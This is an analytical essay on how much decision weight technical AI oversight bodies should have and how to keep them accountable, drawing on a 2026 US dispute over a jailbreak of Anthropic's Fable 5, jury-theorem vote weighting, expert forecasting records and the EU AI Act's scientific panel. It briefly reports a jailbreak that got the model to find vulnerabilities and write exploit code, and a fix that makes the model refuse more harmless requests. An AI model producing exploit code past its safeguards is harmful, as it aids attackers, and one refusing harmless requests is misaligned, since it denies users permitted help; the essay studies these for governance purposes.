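# Giving technical AI oversight bodies extra decision weight while keeping them answerable to the public

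## What does it mean to give a technical body extra weight?

A technical oversight body is a standing group of people, appointed mainly for their technical knowledge, that tests, reviews or rules on artificial intelligence systems. Its decision weight is how far its judgment settles an outcome. Several governments have set up such bodies since 2023, and most of them only advise. Some laws and proposals go further and give the body a vote, a veto, or the power to make decisions that stand unless someone overrules them. Adding weight creates a problem already familiar from other fields, because the experts are unelected and elected officials can seldom check their work for themselves.

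In June 2026 the United States had a dispute of this kind. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), to the general public. Its twin, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The finding reached the government, and late on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a government order to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own employees. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

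Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the jailbreak narrow and arguing that the same standard, applied to all developers, would halt nearly every new release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that at least eight other models, some of them much weaker, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic was testing its own product, but more than 100 security specialists and technology executives also asked the government to lift the order, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. But officials accused Anthropic of releasing Fable before the government had set up the clearinghouse that could have signed off on it, and of knowing that a jailbreak might occur.

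Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter. By the company's own count, the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless requests. Lutnick wrote in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). He kept the final say, reserving the right in a letter to bring back the licence requirement (iTnews, *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*).

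The government had its own testers throughout, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says those evaluations had little influence on what followed, and attributes the outcome to a contest among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. Outsiders have only the company's word for that, because officials had told CAISI that same month to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

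The president appointed Lutnick, so he answers to voters only indirectly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters gave the Democrats both houses of Congress that month, and that more than half said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll combined AI with data centres, and it is hard to know how many of those voters were thinking about the safety of any model, let alone Fable.

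### Five degrees of decision weight

If Congress wanted CAISI's view to count for more next time, that could mean several things. They are easiest to tell apart by what an official who disagrees with CAISI would have to do.

1. Being heard. The body gives its view and the official may ignore it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release but does not approve or ban them, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains.
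2. The duty to answer, or "comply or explain". The official may reject the advice only with published reasons. Under Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, a minister who sets a carbon budget at a different level from the one the Climate Change Committee recommended must publish the reasons.
3. Reserved seats or extra votes. Experts sit on the body that decides. At Europe's Unified Patent Court, appeal panels normally consist of three legally qualified judges and two technically qualified ones, and all five vote.
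4. The standing default. The body's decision takes effect unless someone with authority overrules it in time. Amendments to the US federal sentencing guidelines come into force at least 180 days after the Sentencing Commission submits them, unless Congress passes a law to stop them.
5. The final decision. No politician can set the body's ruling aside in the individual case. The European Central Bank sets interest rates for the euro area, and the EU treaties forbid it to take instructions from governments.

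The steps between these degrees are uneven. Moving from the first to the second requires the official to produce a document, which matters only if somebody reads it and can make trouble over it. The weight of reserved seats depends on their number and the voting rule. On a nine-member board with three expert seats, the experts need two of the other six members to carry a motion. If each expert gets two votes, they hold six of twelve. They still need one ally to carry a motion, but this small change gives them a veto as long as they vote together.

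The standing default makes a bigger change because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. A minister can in practice reject mere advice by ignoring it, but a standing default takes effect unless the minister acts in public to stop it before a deadline. The content of the default therefore matters as much as its strength. "The model stays off the market unless the minister releases it" and "the model goes on sale unless the minister stops it" are both standing defaults, but they favour opposite sides.

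The list ranks legal powers, but a body's influence does not always match them. Transformer judged that the British institute, which has no regulatory powers either, counts for more inside its own government than CAISI does in Washington. The institute's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. But this kind of influence depends on goodwill. The institute sees models before deployment only through voluntary agreements with developers, and in autumn 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. Britain's AI minister then announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be clear-eyed about how permanent any such outcome is (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

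CAISI had even less weight in June, since nobody in the federal government or at the companies was legally obliged to listen to it. The EU's scientific panel at least has a legally defined channel, through which it may send formal warnings about general-purpose models to the European Commission's AI Office. Several American proposals of 2026 would write CAISI's role into statute. For now, American oversight relies on a voluntary accord that the companies' chief executives signed with President Trump in September, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

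A politician's promise to follow a body's conclusions gives the body less weight than any of the last four degrees. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) uses France's Citizens' Convention on Climate as a case study. The convention brought together 150 citizens chosen by lot, who produced 149 proposals. The president had promised to pass these on "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into effect, but the law that followed in 2021 weakened several of the main ones. An expert panel with the same promise and no rule to enforce it would be in the same position.

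### Accountability, independence and control

People use "accountability" for almost any kind of oversight, which is too loose to be useful here. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives a stricter definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Under this definition, an accountable institution must explain itself by making its reasoning and actions visible, answer questions from a forum that can demand a justification, and face consequences if it performs badly.

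In the Fable dispute, the explanation, questioning and consequences were all partial. Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the national security concern, and the public learned the terms on which Lutnick lifted it partly because Reuters saw his letter. Questions from Congress about why CAISI had stopped publishing came only in August. Any consequences came in a November election in which neither Lutnick nor the president was on the ballot.

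A body is independent if nobody can tell it what to conclude, and controlled if somebody can. An independent body can still be fairly accountable. The European Central Bank takes no instructions, yet its president appears several times a year before a committee of the European Parliament to explain its decisions and take questions. The bank does well on the first two parts of the definition of accountability but poorly on the third, because the Parliament cannot dismiss anyone over an interest rate.

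CAISI has moved the other way, towards more control and less accountability. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. Both could be right, but neither effect would give the public an explanation or anyone to question.

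In another example, the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Although dismissal is a consequence, this one is better described as control than accountability, because after four days he had almost no official conduct to answer for.

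Giving a technical body more decision weight also changes who has to answer for the outcome. If the body only advises, the minister answers for the outcome, whatever the advice was. If the body makes the final decision, the minister can truthfully say that the decision was not his, and the body must answer for it. Under a standing default, the body must answer for its decision and the minister for letting it stand. A reform that adds weight without changing the arrangements for explanation, questioning and consequences can produce decisions for which nobody has to answer.

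### Why legislatures delegate, and what they lose

Legislatures often hand decisions to unelected bodies such as central banks and regulatory agencies. The first reason is that these bodies know more about their subject. To find out whether Amazon's discovery mattered, someone had to put the same requests to a range of other models and compare the results. Legislators cannot do that and would struggle to judge between two parties who had. Ter-Minassian argues more generally that science reaches its conclusions by testing rather than by majority, and that public discussion of AI swings between exaggerated threats and unrealistic optimism.

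The second reason, speed, is weaker than it looks. AI development does move faster than legislation, as Ter-Minassian says, and no parliament could have passed a law in the three days between Fable's release and the order against it. But an executive department acted in that time without delegating anything to a technical body. The need for speed is therefore a reason not to leave each case to the legislature, but a much weaker reason not to leave it to a minister. The government had no settled way of judging the evidence that Friday, so the problem was again one of knowledge.

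The third reason is what economists call credible commitment, and it would apply even if ministers knew as much as the experts. A government may sincerely promise to block unsafe models, but it may be tempted to give way if the model in question is popular, the developer is important to the stock market and a foreign rival is close behind. Developers can foresee this and may spend less on safety because of it. The threat is easier to believe if the decision belongs to a body that gains nothing by giving way. Such a body can also reassure a company that has met the standard that the government will not recall its model after a week of bad press. Lutnick's letter offered little assurance of either kind, because he could reimpose the controls if "circumstances change". Anthropic asked for a durable process with rules in regulation that apply equally to every frontier developer.

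A commitment is credible only if it is hard to break. But Rost, whose main subject is the hypothetical case of government by a superintelligent machine, argues that delegation to human institutions has worked because whoever delegates can monitor the institution, judge its performance and take the power back. If the legislature can take the power back too easily, its commitment means little, but if doing so is too hard, it has given up the safeguard that made delegation tolerable. Much of the design of these bodies, from terms of office to deadlines for an override, is an attempt to balance these two risks.

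Moving decisions from legislatures to specialists also has drawbacks when it works as intended. Ter-Minassian argues that specialists can miss social and ethical effects outside their field, and that their policies may not match what the public cares about. She cites experimental work suggesting that people see regulation as more legitimate when consultation is inclusive. Specialists also have a narrower remit than a legislature, which can weigh competing goods and strike a bargain between them. Testers whose job is to find cyber risks, for example, have no particular reason to consider the harm to security teams who were using the model to defend their own systems. That harm was among the main complaints in the specialists' open letter.

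### Weight on one question, advice on another

In arguing for expert leadership, Ter-Minassian cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a case where epidemiological expertise had to override public opinion. I think this example needs to be split into parts.

Epidemiologists could estimate how fast Covid-19 would spread with schools open, but deciding how much schooling to give up to slow it was a value judgment. In France and Britain, ministers ordered the lockdowns and had to defend them.

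The Fable dispute divides in the same way. A competent tester can determine whether the bypass worked, whether weaker models could do the same and whether the new filter stops it, and a minister's opinion adds nothing on those questions. Testing cannot settle whether the remaining danger justified taking the model away from everyone who used it. A legislature could therefore give a body's technical findings more weight than its opinions on acceptable risk. Its finding that a model had failed a test might stand unless the minister overruled it within a fixed time, while its opinion on whether the risk was worth taking remained advice.

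The two are harder to separate than this suggests, because somebody has to set the pass mark. Anthropic acknowledges that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it. Testers can assign those scores, but the score at which a model must come off the market is a judgment about how much danger people should accept in return for the model's benefits. Whoever sets it has answered much of the second question before any test begins.

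## Why should experts' judgments count for more, and when should they not?

Suppose a legislature has set the pass mark for new AI models, and a board of five only has to decide whether a particular model meets it. One member is a security specialist who gets such questions right 80% of the time. The other four are capable people from other fields who have read the file and get them right 60% of the time. Under some strong assumptions, we can calculate exactly how many votes the specialist should have.

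### Condorcet's theorem and the optimal weights

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the simplest case in 1785. A group votes by simple majority between two answers, one right and one wrong, that are equally likely to be correct. Each member has the same probability p of being right, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding members makes the majority less accurate. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, calculate that three voters who are each right 60% of the time reach 64.8% together, and seven reach 71%.

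Members of a mixed board are not equally accurate. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman independently of them, found the best rule for members of unequal accuracy. Each member's vote gets the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the side with the larger total weight wins. The logarithm is easiest to understand by starting from the odds. Before anyone votes, the odds that the model passes are even. The specialist is right four times for every time she is wrong, so her vote multiplies the odds by 4 in the direction she chooses. A lay member's vote multiplies them by only 1.5. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which is what counting votes amounts to. In natural logarithms the specialist's weight is 1.39 and each lay member's is 0.41, so she should have about 3.4 votes for each one of theirs.

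With equal votes, the board is right 75.2% of the time. This happens when the specialist is right and at least two of the other four join her (0.8 × 0.821), or when she is wrong and at least three of them outvote her (0.2 × 0.475). The specialist deciding alone would be right 80% of the time, almost five points more often. Optimal weights raise the board's figure to 80.5%, so the four lay members can add at most half a point to the specialist's accuracy.

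The optimal rule for this board gives the specialist 3.4 votes, so her judgment stands unless all four lay members vote against it.

Lay members improve decisions more on some boards than on others. Shapley and Grofman consider a board with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. One of the strong members deciding alone is right 90% of the time, an equal vote 87.7%, and a weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the two strong members when they agree and the majority of the other three when they do not.

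Briefing the lay members is another way to improve a board. If a good briefing raised the accuracy of the four lay members of the first board from 60% to 70%, equal voting would be right 86.3% of the time, well above anything that weights could achieve before the briefing. The specialist's optimal weight would then be about 1.6 lay votes, which on a board of five produces the same results as equal voting. Ter-Minassian cites courses that teach policymakers the core principles of a scientific subject so that they can use the evidence. But if the specialist gives the briefing, the lay members may pick up her mistakes along with her knowledge, and their votes are then no longer independent of hers. At France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, some participants felt that the experts were steering the discussion.

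### What shared errors do

Independence among the experts themselves matters at least as much. If five specialists are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. If they always agree, it is right 80% of the time, the same as a single specialist. Most real panels would fall somewhere between. Suppose the five rely on one shared judgment, itself right 80% of the time, in half of all cases and judge separately in the other half. Their majority vote is then right 87.1% of the time, and adding more specialists of the same kind could not raise that above 90%.

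A secret ballot does not fix this, because members can make the same mistake without speaking to one another if they have read the same evidence, trained in the same methods or accepted the same hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls these common causes and describes a more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem that allows for them. In that version, larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off below certainty because it is limited by the evidence their members share. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* proves the limiting case, in which every voter receives the same signal and votes by it. The group is then exactly as likely to be right as a single voter, however large it is and however its votes are weighted.

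Many things can lead AI testers to make the same mistake. They often use the same public benchmarks, work under access terms set by the developer, and have a few days to examine the same model. An error in a widely used test would mislead all of them in the same direction. An outside team from Amazon found the way around Fable's safeguards. One team with a different approach can add more than several teams that repeat earlier tests.

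Shapley and Grofman suggest treating a group of members who tend to err together as a bloc. This means working out the best decision rule inside the bloc, estimating how often the bloc is right, and giving it the weight of one voter with that accuracy. If five specialists who always agree replaced the one specialist on the first board, they should still have 3.4 lay votes between them. Weighing them one by one would give them 17, so the four lay members could never affect the result, and the board would be right 80% of the time instead of 80.5%.

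The difference is tiny because the lay members in this example know so little. It would be larger if they knew something that the specialists did not, for instance how defenders in hospitals or banks were using the model. The bloc rule therefore implies that a legislature should be slow to count heads. If a body has nine technical members and seven of them come from the same few laboratories, its majorities are weaker evidence than they appear to be. (Those members may also have financial reasons to agree, but that is a question about who should sit on the board.)

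### Can anyone measure an AI expert's accuracy?

The formula needs a value for p. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call the assumption that everyone knows the members' competence "very restrictive". If the value is wrong, the extra votes can do harm. The table shows what happens to the first board if the specialist keeps her 3.4 votes but her accuracy is above or below the 80% that justified them. The lay members' accuracy stays at 60% throughout.

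| Specialist's true accuracy | Equal votes | Specialist has 3.4 votes | Specialist decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| 70% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 70.0% |
| 80% | 75.2% | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 78.6% | 89.0% | 90.0% |

The expert's extra votes help only if she is right more than about 69% of the time. It takes a long record to tell an expert who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 69% of the time. Even over 50 decisions whose correct answers later became known, the first expert could easily score 11 points above or below 80% by chance.

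Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study how a group can weight its experts using their scores on past questions. They show that no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For short records they analyse a more cautious weight, the past success rate minus one half. An expert who is right 99% of the time gets about 11 times the weight of a 60% member under the logarithmic formula, but only about five times under the cautious one. The cautious weight therefore prevents the group from making full use of one outstanding member.

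More hopefully, *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem or the Miracle of Aggregation* (2021) finds that weighting votes by competence can work for almost any group whose members are too incompetent for a simple majority to work, even if the weights contain random errors. But random errors tend to cancel out among many voters, and a board of five or nine has few. A government's errors in rating experts may not be random either. A minister who likes cautious experts, or permissive ones, will overrate all of them.

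In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast long-term risks. Some were specialists in the subjects concerned, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction on all kinds of questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both clearly beat educated members of the public, and both underestimated AI progress.

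That result supports giving experts some extra weight over lay people, but no more weight than good generalists. The experts and generalists also erred in the same direction. The 38 answers took three years to produce, and they are fewer than the 50 decisions in the calculation above.

Experts' forecasts were worse in a more recent survey. In November and December 2025 the institute asked its expert panel for the best score any AI model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented under the post that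 the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the 2026 forecast was off by about three problems. Even so, the model reached 33% four years earlier than the median expert expected.

Not all the evidence points this way. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a separate forecasting exercise and finds that its combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks but underestimated companies' revenue growth. Experts also disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Disagreement is good for independence, but it also means that whoever appoints three experts from such a field can to some extent choose the answer.

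These are all forecasts, and forecasting is different from testing. An expert who is poor at predicting what models will do in 2030 may still be excellent at testing whether a current model can write working exploit code. Her p depends on both the person and the type of question. The forecasting record is therefore a strong reason not to give experts extra votes on questions like "will this capability be dangerous within two years?" but a much weaker reason not to give them extra votes on whether a filter works.

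Shapley and Grofman list several ways to estimate competence, the most direct being a track record on questions with known answers. Without such a record, experts can rate one another, or an organiser can count how often each member agrees with the majority. Counting agreement fails when members share the same errors. On the programming question, it would have made a forecaster close to the median look like the best judge on the panel, and the top quarter of superforecasters, who expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, look unreliable.

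A government could build a track record for testers by giving them a series of models, some with deliberately planted weaknesses and some without, and counting how many they sort correctly. Forecasters are already accumulating records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions about the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI system can complete with 80% success. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The groups differed more on when the figure will reach eight hours, with median forecasts of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

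### Knowing better and being in charge

Even a reliable value for p would not settle who should decide. The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks competence should count for a great deal. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that most voters are either indifferent to politics or follow it like sports fans, accepting whatever suits their side. Since one vote almost never changes the result, they have little reason to become better informed. He compares the electorate to a jury. A defendant is entitled to jurors who understand the case, and he thinks citizens are similarly entitled to competence from people who make high-stakes decisions over them.

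Brennan's remedies include extra votes for people who pass an exam and a council of citizens who have passed one, which could veto laws but not make them. The council most resembles a technical oversight body with a veto, although its members would qualify through general political knowledge rather than expertise in a particular field. He also considers the objection that political knowledge is unevenly spread among social groups, so a test would give some groups more power than others.

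In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts, as Brennan does, that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others. He also argues that democracy owes part of its authority to its tendency to decide well, since if fairness were all that mattered, we could decide by coin toss. But he denies that knowing better gives people the right to rule, though they may deserve to be heard. He holds that ruling over people who do not accept your superior judgment requires a justification they could not reasonably reject, and he thinks no way of picking out the wise meets that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia summarises his position as a demand that the difference in competence be identifiable beyond reasonable doubt.

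The two are arguing mainly about who should vote in elections. Estlund's objection applies less to an AI board with a narrow remit from an elected legislature, because citizens keep their equal votes and their representatives can take the remit back. It still applies to the choice of members. If a government cannot show that its chosen experts are more accurate than the ones it passed over, those passed over and everyone who agrees with them can fairly ask why the chosen experts' votes count three times. A published test record would partly answer that complaint. The objection becomes stronger the harder it is to take the remit back, and also if the board starts deciding questions its members have no special knowledge of.

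Thomas Christiano's *The Rule of the Many* (1996) offers a way to limit an oversight body to questions within its expertise. Citizens, as equals, choose the basic aims of their society, and politicians, officials and experts work out the means. An expert can then have a great deal of influence without having more political authority than anyone else, because she had no greater share in choosing the aims she carries out. Citizens still need a way to tell whether experts are really pursuing those aims. For this, Christiano relies partly on intermediaries such as politicians, journalists and interest groups, who understand the specialists' work well enough to question it and the public's concerns well enough to explain it to them.

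### Why "how much risk is acceptable" belongs to neither side

Christiano's division doesn't quite work for model releases, as the weighted vote shows. It would let the public set the standard a model must meet and leave the testing to experts.

Suppose the specialist and three of the four lay members on the first board judge a model safe, and the fourth lay member judges it dangerous. If the odds of safety start even, the specialist's vote multiplies them by 4, the three agreeing lay votes multiply them by 1.5 each, and the dissenting vote divides them by 1.5. The result is odds of 9 to 1, or a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. The board must then decide whether that risk is low enough to release the model.

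The formula clearly favors release, but only because it treats releasing a dangerous model and holding back a safe one as equally bad, an assumption Shapley and Grofman note in passing. If releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad, the board should release only when the odds of safety are better than 10 to 1. With one lay member dissenting, the odds are 9 to 1, so the board should hold the model back. If all five members judged the model safe, the odds would be just over 20 to 1 and the board could release it. If releasing a dangerous model is only five times as bad, the board can release it despite the dissent.

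Track records cannot be used to tell who is better at judging whether the right number is five or ten, because no later event will reveal the answer. Nitzan and Paroush derive their rule for people "with identical objectives", and Shapley and Grofman say their models do not apply where people's preferences differ so much that they could not agree, even in principle, on the criteria for choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that some philosophers believe moral questions have correct answers, in which case a jury theorem could in principle cover them. But these philosophers would still have to explain how to identify the people who get those answers right more often.

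Citizens therefore seem to be the ones who should set the number, but in practice they are unlikely to do so. They want both protection from cyberattacks and good models, and elections don't measure how much of one they would give up for the other. Legislators usually write a phrase like "unreasonable risk" into a law and leave the oversight body to interpret it. The body then has to choose a number, openly or not, every time it decides a case.

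Testers cannot avoid value judgments by sticking to facts. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People need more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A tester who reports "no dangerous capability found" after three days of trying has made the same kind of judgment in deciding when to stop.

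Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to others. This is useful advice for a technical oversight body. It could report "about a 10% chance that this bypass gives an attacker something that weaker models do not", and a minister or a statute could set the threshold for a yes or a no. This would separate the estimate from the decision fairly clearly, but testers would have to give probabilities, which they may be bad at and may be reluctant to put their names to. They would also still make some choices themselves, including which dangers to look for and how much time to spend on each. The more serious difficulty may be political, since a minister who has to name the acceptable chance of a disaster in advance can expect to be reminded of that number afterwards.

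### When unelected officials decide better

The discussion so far assumes that the expert and the politician both want the right answer. Two economic models drop that assumption and compare the incentives each has to look for it.

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole imagine an official who knows which of two actions is better for the public. Voters don't know, but they think one is more likely to be right. The official may share the public's interests or want the opposite, and he cares about both getting the policy he believes in and staying in office. Elections let voters remove officials whose interests differ from theirs, and the prospect of an election disciplines the rest. But an official who wants badly enough to keep his job will pick the popular action even when he knows the other is better, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering.

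Suppose the popular action is right 60% of the time and 75% of officials share the public's interests. A politician who always does what is popular is then right 60% of the time, while an official who never faces re-election follows his own view and is right 75% of the time. If only 55% of officials shared the public's interests, the politician would do better. So the case for the unelected official depends on his being more likely to share the public's interests than the public's first guess is to be right.

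Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials do best when voters know little about which action is right, when it is hard to find out, and when the results of a decision take a long time to appear. Most questions about frontier models meet the first two conditions, but the third varies. Voters may know within days if a jailbreak lets criminals into bank systems. If a model gives slow, diffuse help to people designing a pathogen, voters may not know before the next election, or ever. On this reasoning, the case for an unelected body is stronger for biological risks than for many cyber risks.

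But they also conclude that the most important decisions should go to elected officials, and that unelected officials should have less discretion than elected ones. Cutting off every user of an AI model is that important a decision, which is a reason to leave it to someone voters can remove.

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini assume that politicians want to do well enough to win re-election, while bureaucrats want to look talented to fellow professionals, who may offer them their next job. When nobody is sure whether the person in charge has the necessary ability, bureaucrats work harder, because a good result will improve their reputation. Politicians have less reason to try, because their re-election then depends more on luck and talent and less on effort. They conclude that bureaucrats are better for technical tasks where ability matters more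 than effort, and where people are very unsure whether the decision-maker has that ability.

They find no clear answer for decisions that take from some people and give to others. In a sequel (2008) they add that politicians are preferable when society's preferences are uncertain or when the losers need compensation, and bureaucrats when short-term thinking is a problem or when vested interests have a lot at stake. AI regulation has all four features, but in different parts of the job. Short-term thinking and vested interests are reasons to have bureaucrats determine the test result, while uncertain preferences and the need to compensate losers are reasons to leave the release decision to politicians.

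The bureaucrats in this model do good work because other experts are watching. That condition did not hold for CAISI, the American testing body, in the summer of 2026. Officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments, so its staff could no longer gain or lose standing among outside specialists based on whether they were right.

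## How much say do public AI expert bodies have today?

Most public bodies of AI experts work by invitation or agreement, but the European Union has written one into law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 68, the panel advises and supports the AI Office, and its members may not seek or take instructions from anyone.

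The AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the two are legally the same body. The Commission therefore chooses the panel's members, helps run the panel, receives its advice and decides whether to act on it.

### How the Commission set up the panel

The European Commission set the panel's working rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). For each term, the Commission decides how many experts it needs, up to 60, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a committee of member-state representatives. It then invites applications and picks the members, who serve two-year terms that it can renew. During their term, members may not work for an AI developer, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

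Nationality quotas limit who can be chosen for the panel. It must have one to three members from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that qualified people apply. Nationals of these countries must also make up at least four-fifths of the panel. The European Commission filled all 60 seats, and its published list shows that all 27 EU countries have a member and seven have the maximum of three. Eleven members come from outside the quota countries, one below the limit of 12, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, two Americans and a Chinese national. Having so many nationalities on the panel may make shared mistakes a little less likely.

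The Commission may end a member's term if the member resigns, breaks the rules on independence and conflicts of interest, or fails to keep information confidential. Disagreeing with the Commission is not a ground for dismissal. But the terms are short, and the regulation does not require an explanation when a member's term is not renewed.

The AI Office also provides the panel's secretariat, together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and checks that the panel follows its rules of procedure. The panel adopts those rules by majority vote, but the secretariat must propose them and agree to them. Members recommend a chair and vice-chair from among themselves, and the Commission appoints them. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës.

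For each task, the Commission consults the chair and may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. National authorities that want the panel's help with their own enforcement must apply through the AI Office, which can refuse if it gives reasons. Members can, however, start preparing a formal warning at any time without anyone's permission. The Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they are apparently not paid for warnings they prepare on their own initiative.

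### The qualified alert

This formal warning is called a qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send one if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model "with systemic risk".

*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview of the panel's powers, explains that second category. A model belongs in it if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Developers of such models have extra duties to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, and they are supposed to notify the Commission when a model qualifies.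 According to the explanatory note in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, alerts exist partly to point the AI Office to models that it should perhaps put in this category.

An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 out of 60. The majority is of all members, not just those voting, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used this method for alerts, members who did not respond would in effect count in favour.

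The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to demand documents from the developer, test the model or ask the developer to take measures. It can ask for more information, and the two weeks do not start until the alert is complete. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert. If it decides to act, it first informs the Board, and the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

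### The request for information

The panel cannot itself make a developer hand over documents or information. Under Article 91, it can ask the Commission to demand them, and the Commission "may" agree. The rapporteur for one of the panel's tasks makes the request, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the panel cannot do the task without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office weighs the panel's need against the developer's interest in keeping its trade secrets and can refuse, but it must tell the panel why.

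Read literally, the regulation allows only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission or the secretariat to request evidence. Members who start work on an alert by themselves would therefore have to ask for a rapporteur first, though they may still use publicly available information.

Even when the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see the material, for a limited time, and the Office can still refuse them if it foresees a security risk. If these three people conclude that the material justifies an alert, they need 31 votes, at least 28 of them from members who have not seen the evidence. The 31 votes would be much closer to one judgment by three people than to 31 independent judgments, and under Shapley and Grofman's bloc rule they should count for little more than the three alone.

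| | Qualified alert | Request for information |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed on a panel of 60 | 31 members | 20 members, plus a rapporteur |
| Who can begin | Any members | The rapporteur for a task |
| Time for the AI Office to respond | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| Duty to give the panel reasons for refusing | None stated | Yes |
| Duty to tell the Board about refusals | None stated | Yes, in regular reports |

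The last two rows are odd because the AI Office must justify refusing to collect documents for the panel, but the regulation does not require it to justify closing an alert that most of the panel voted to send. The member states' representatives on the Board hear about an alert before the AI Office acts on it, but they may never hear about it if the office does not act.

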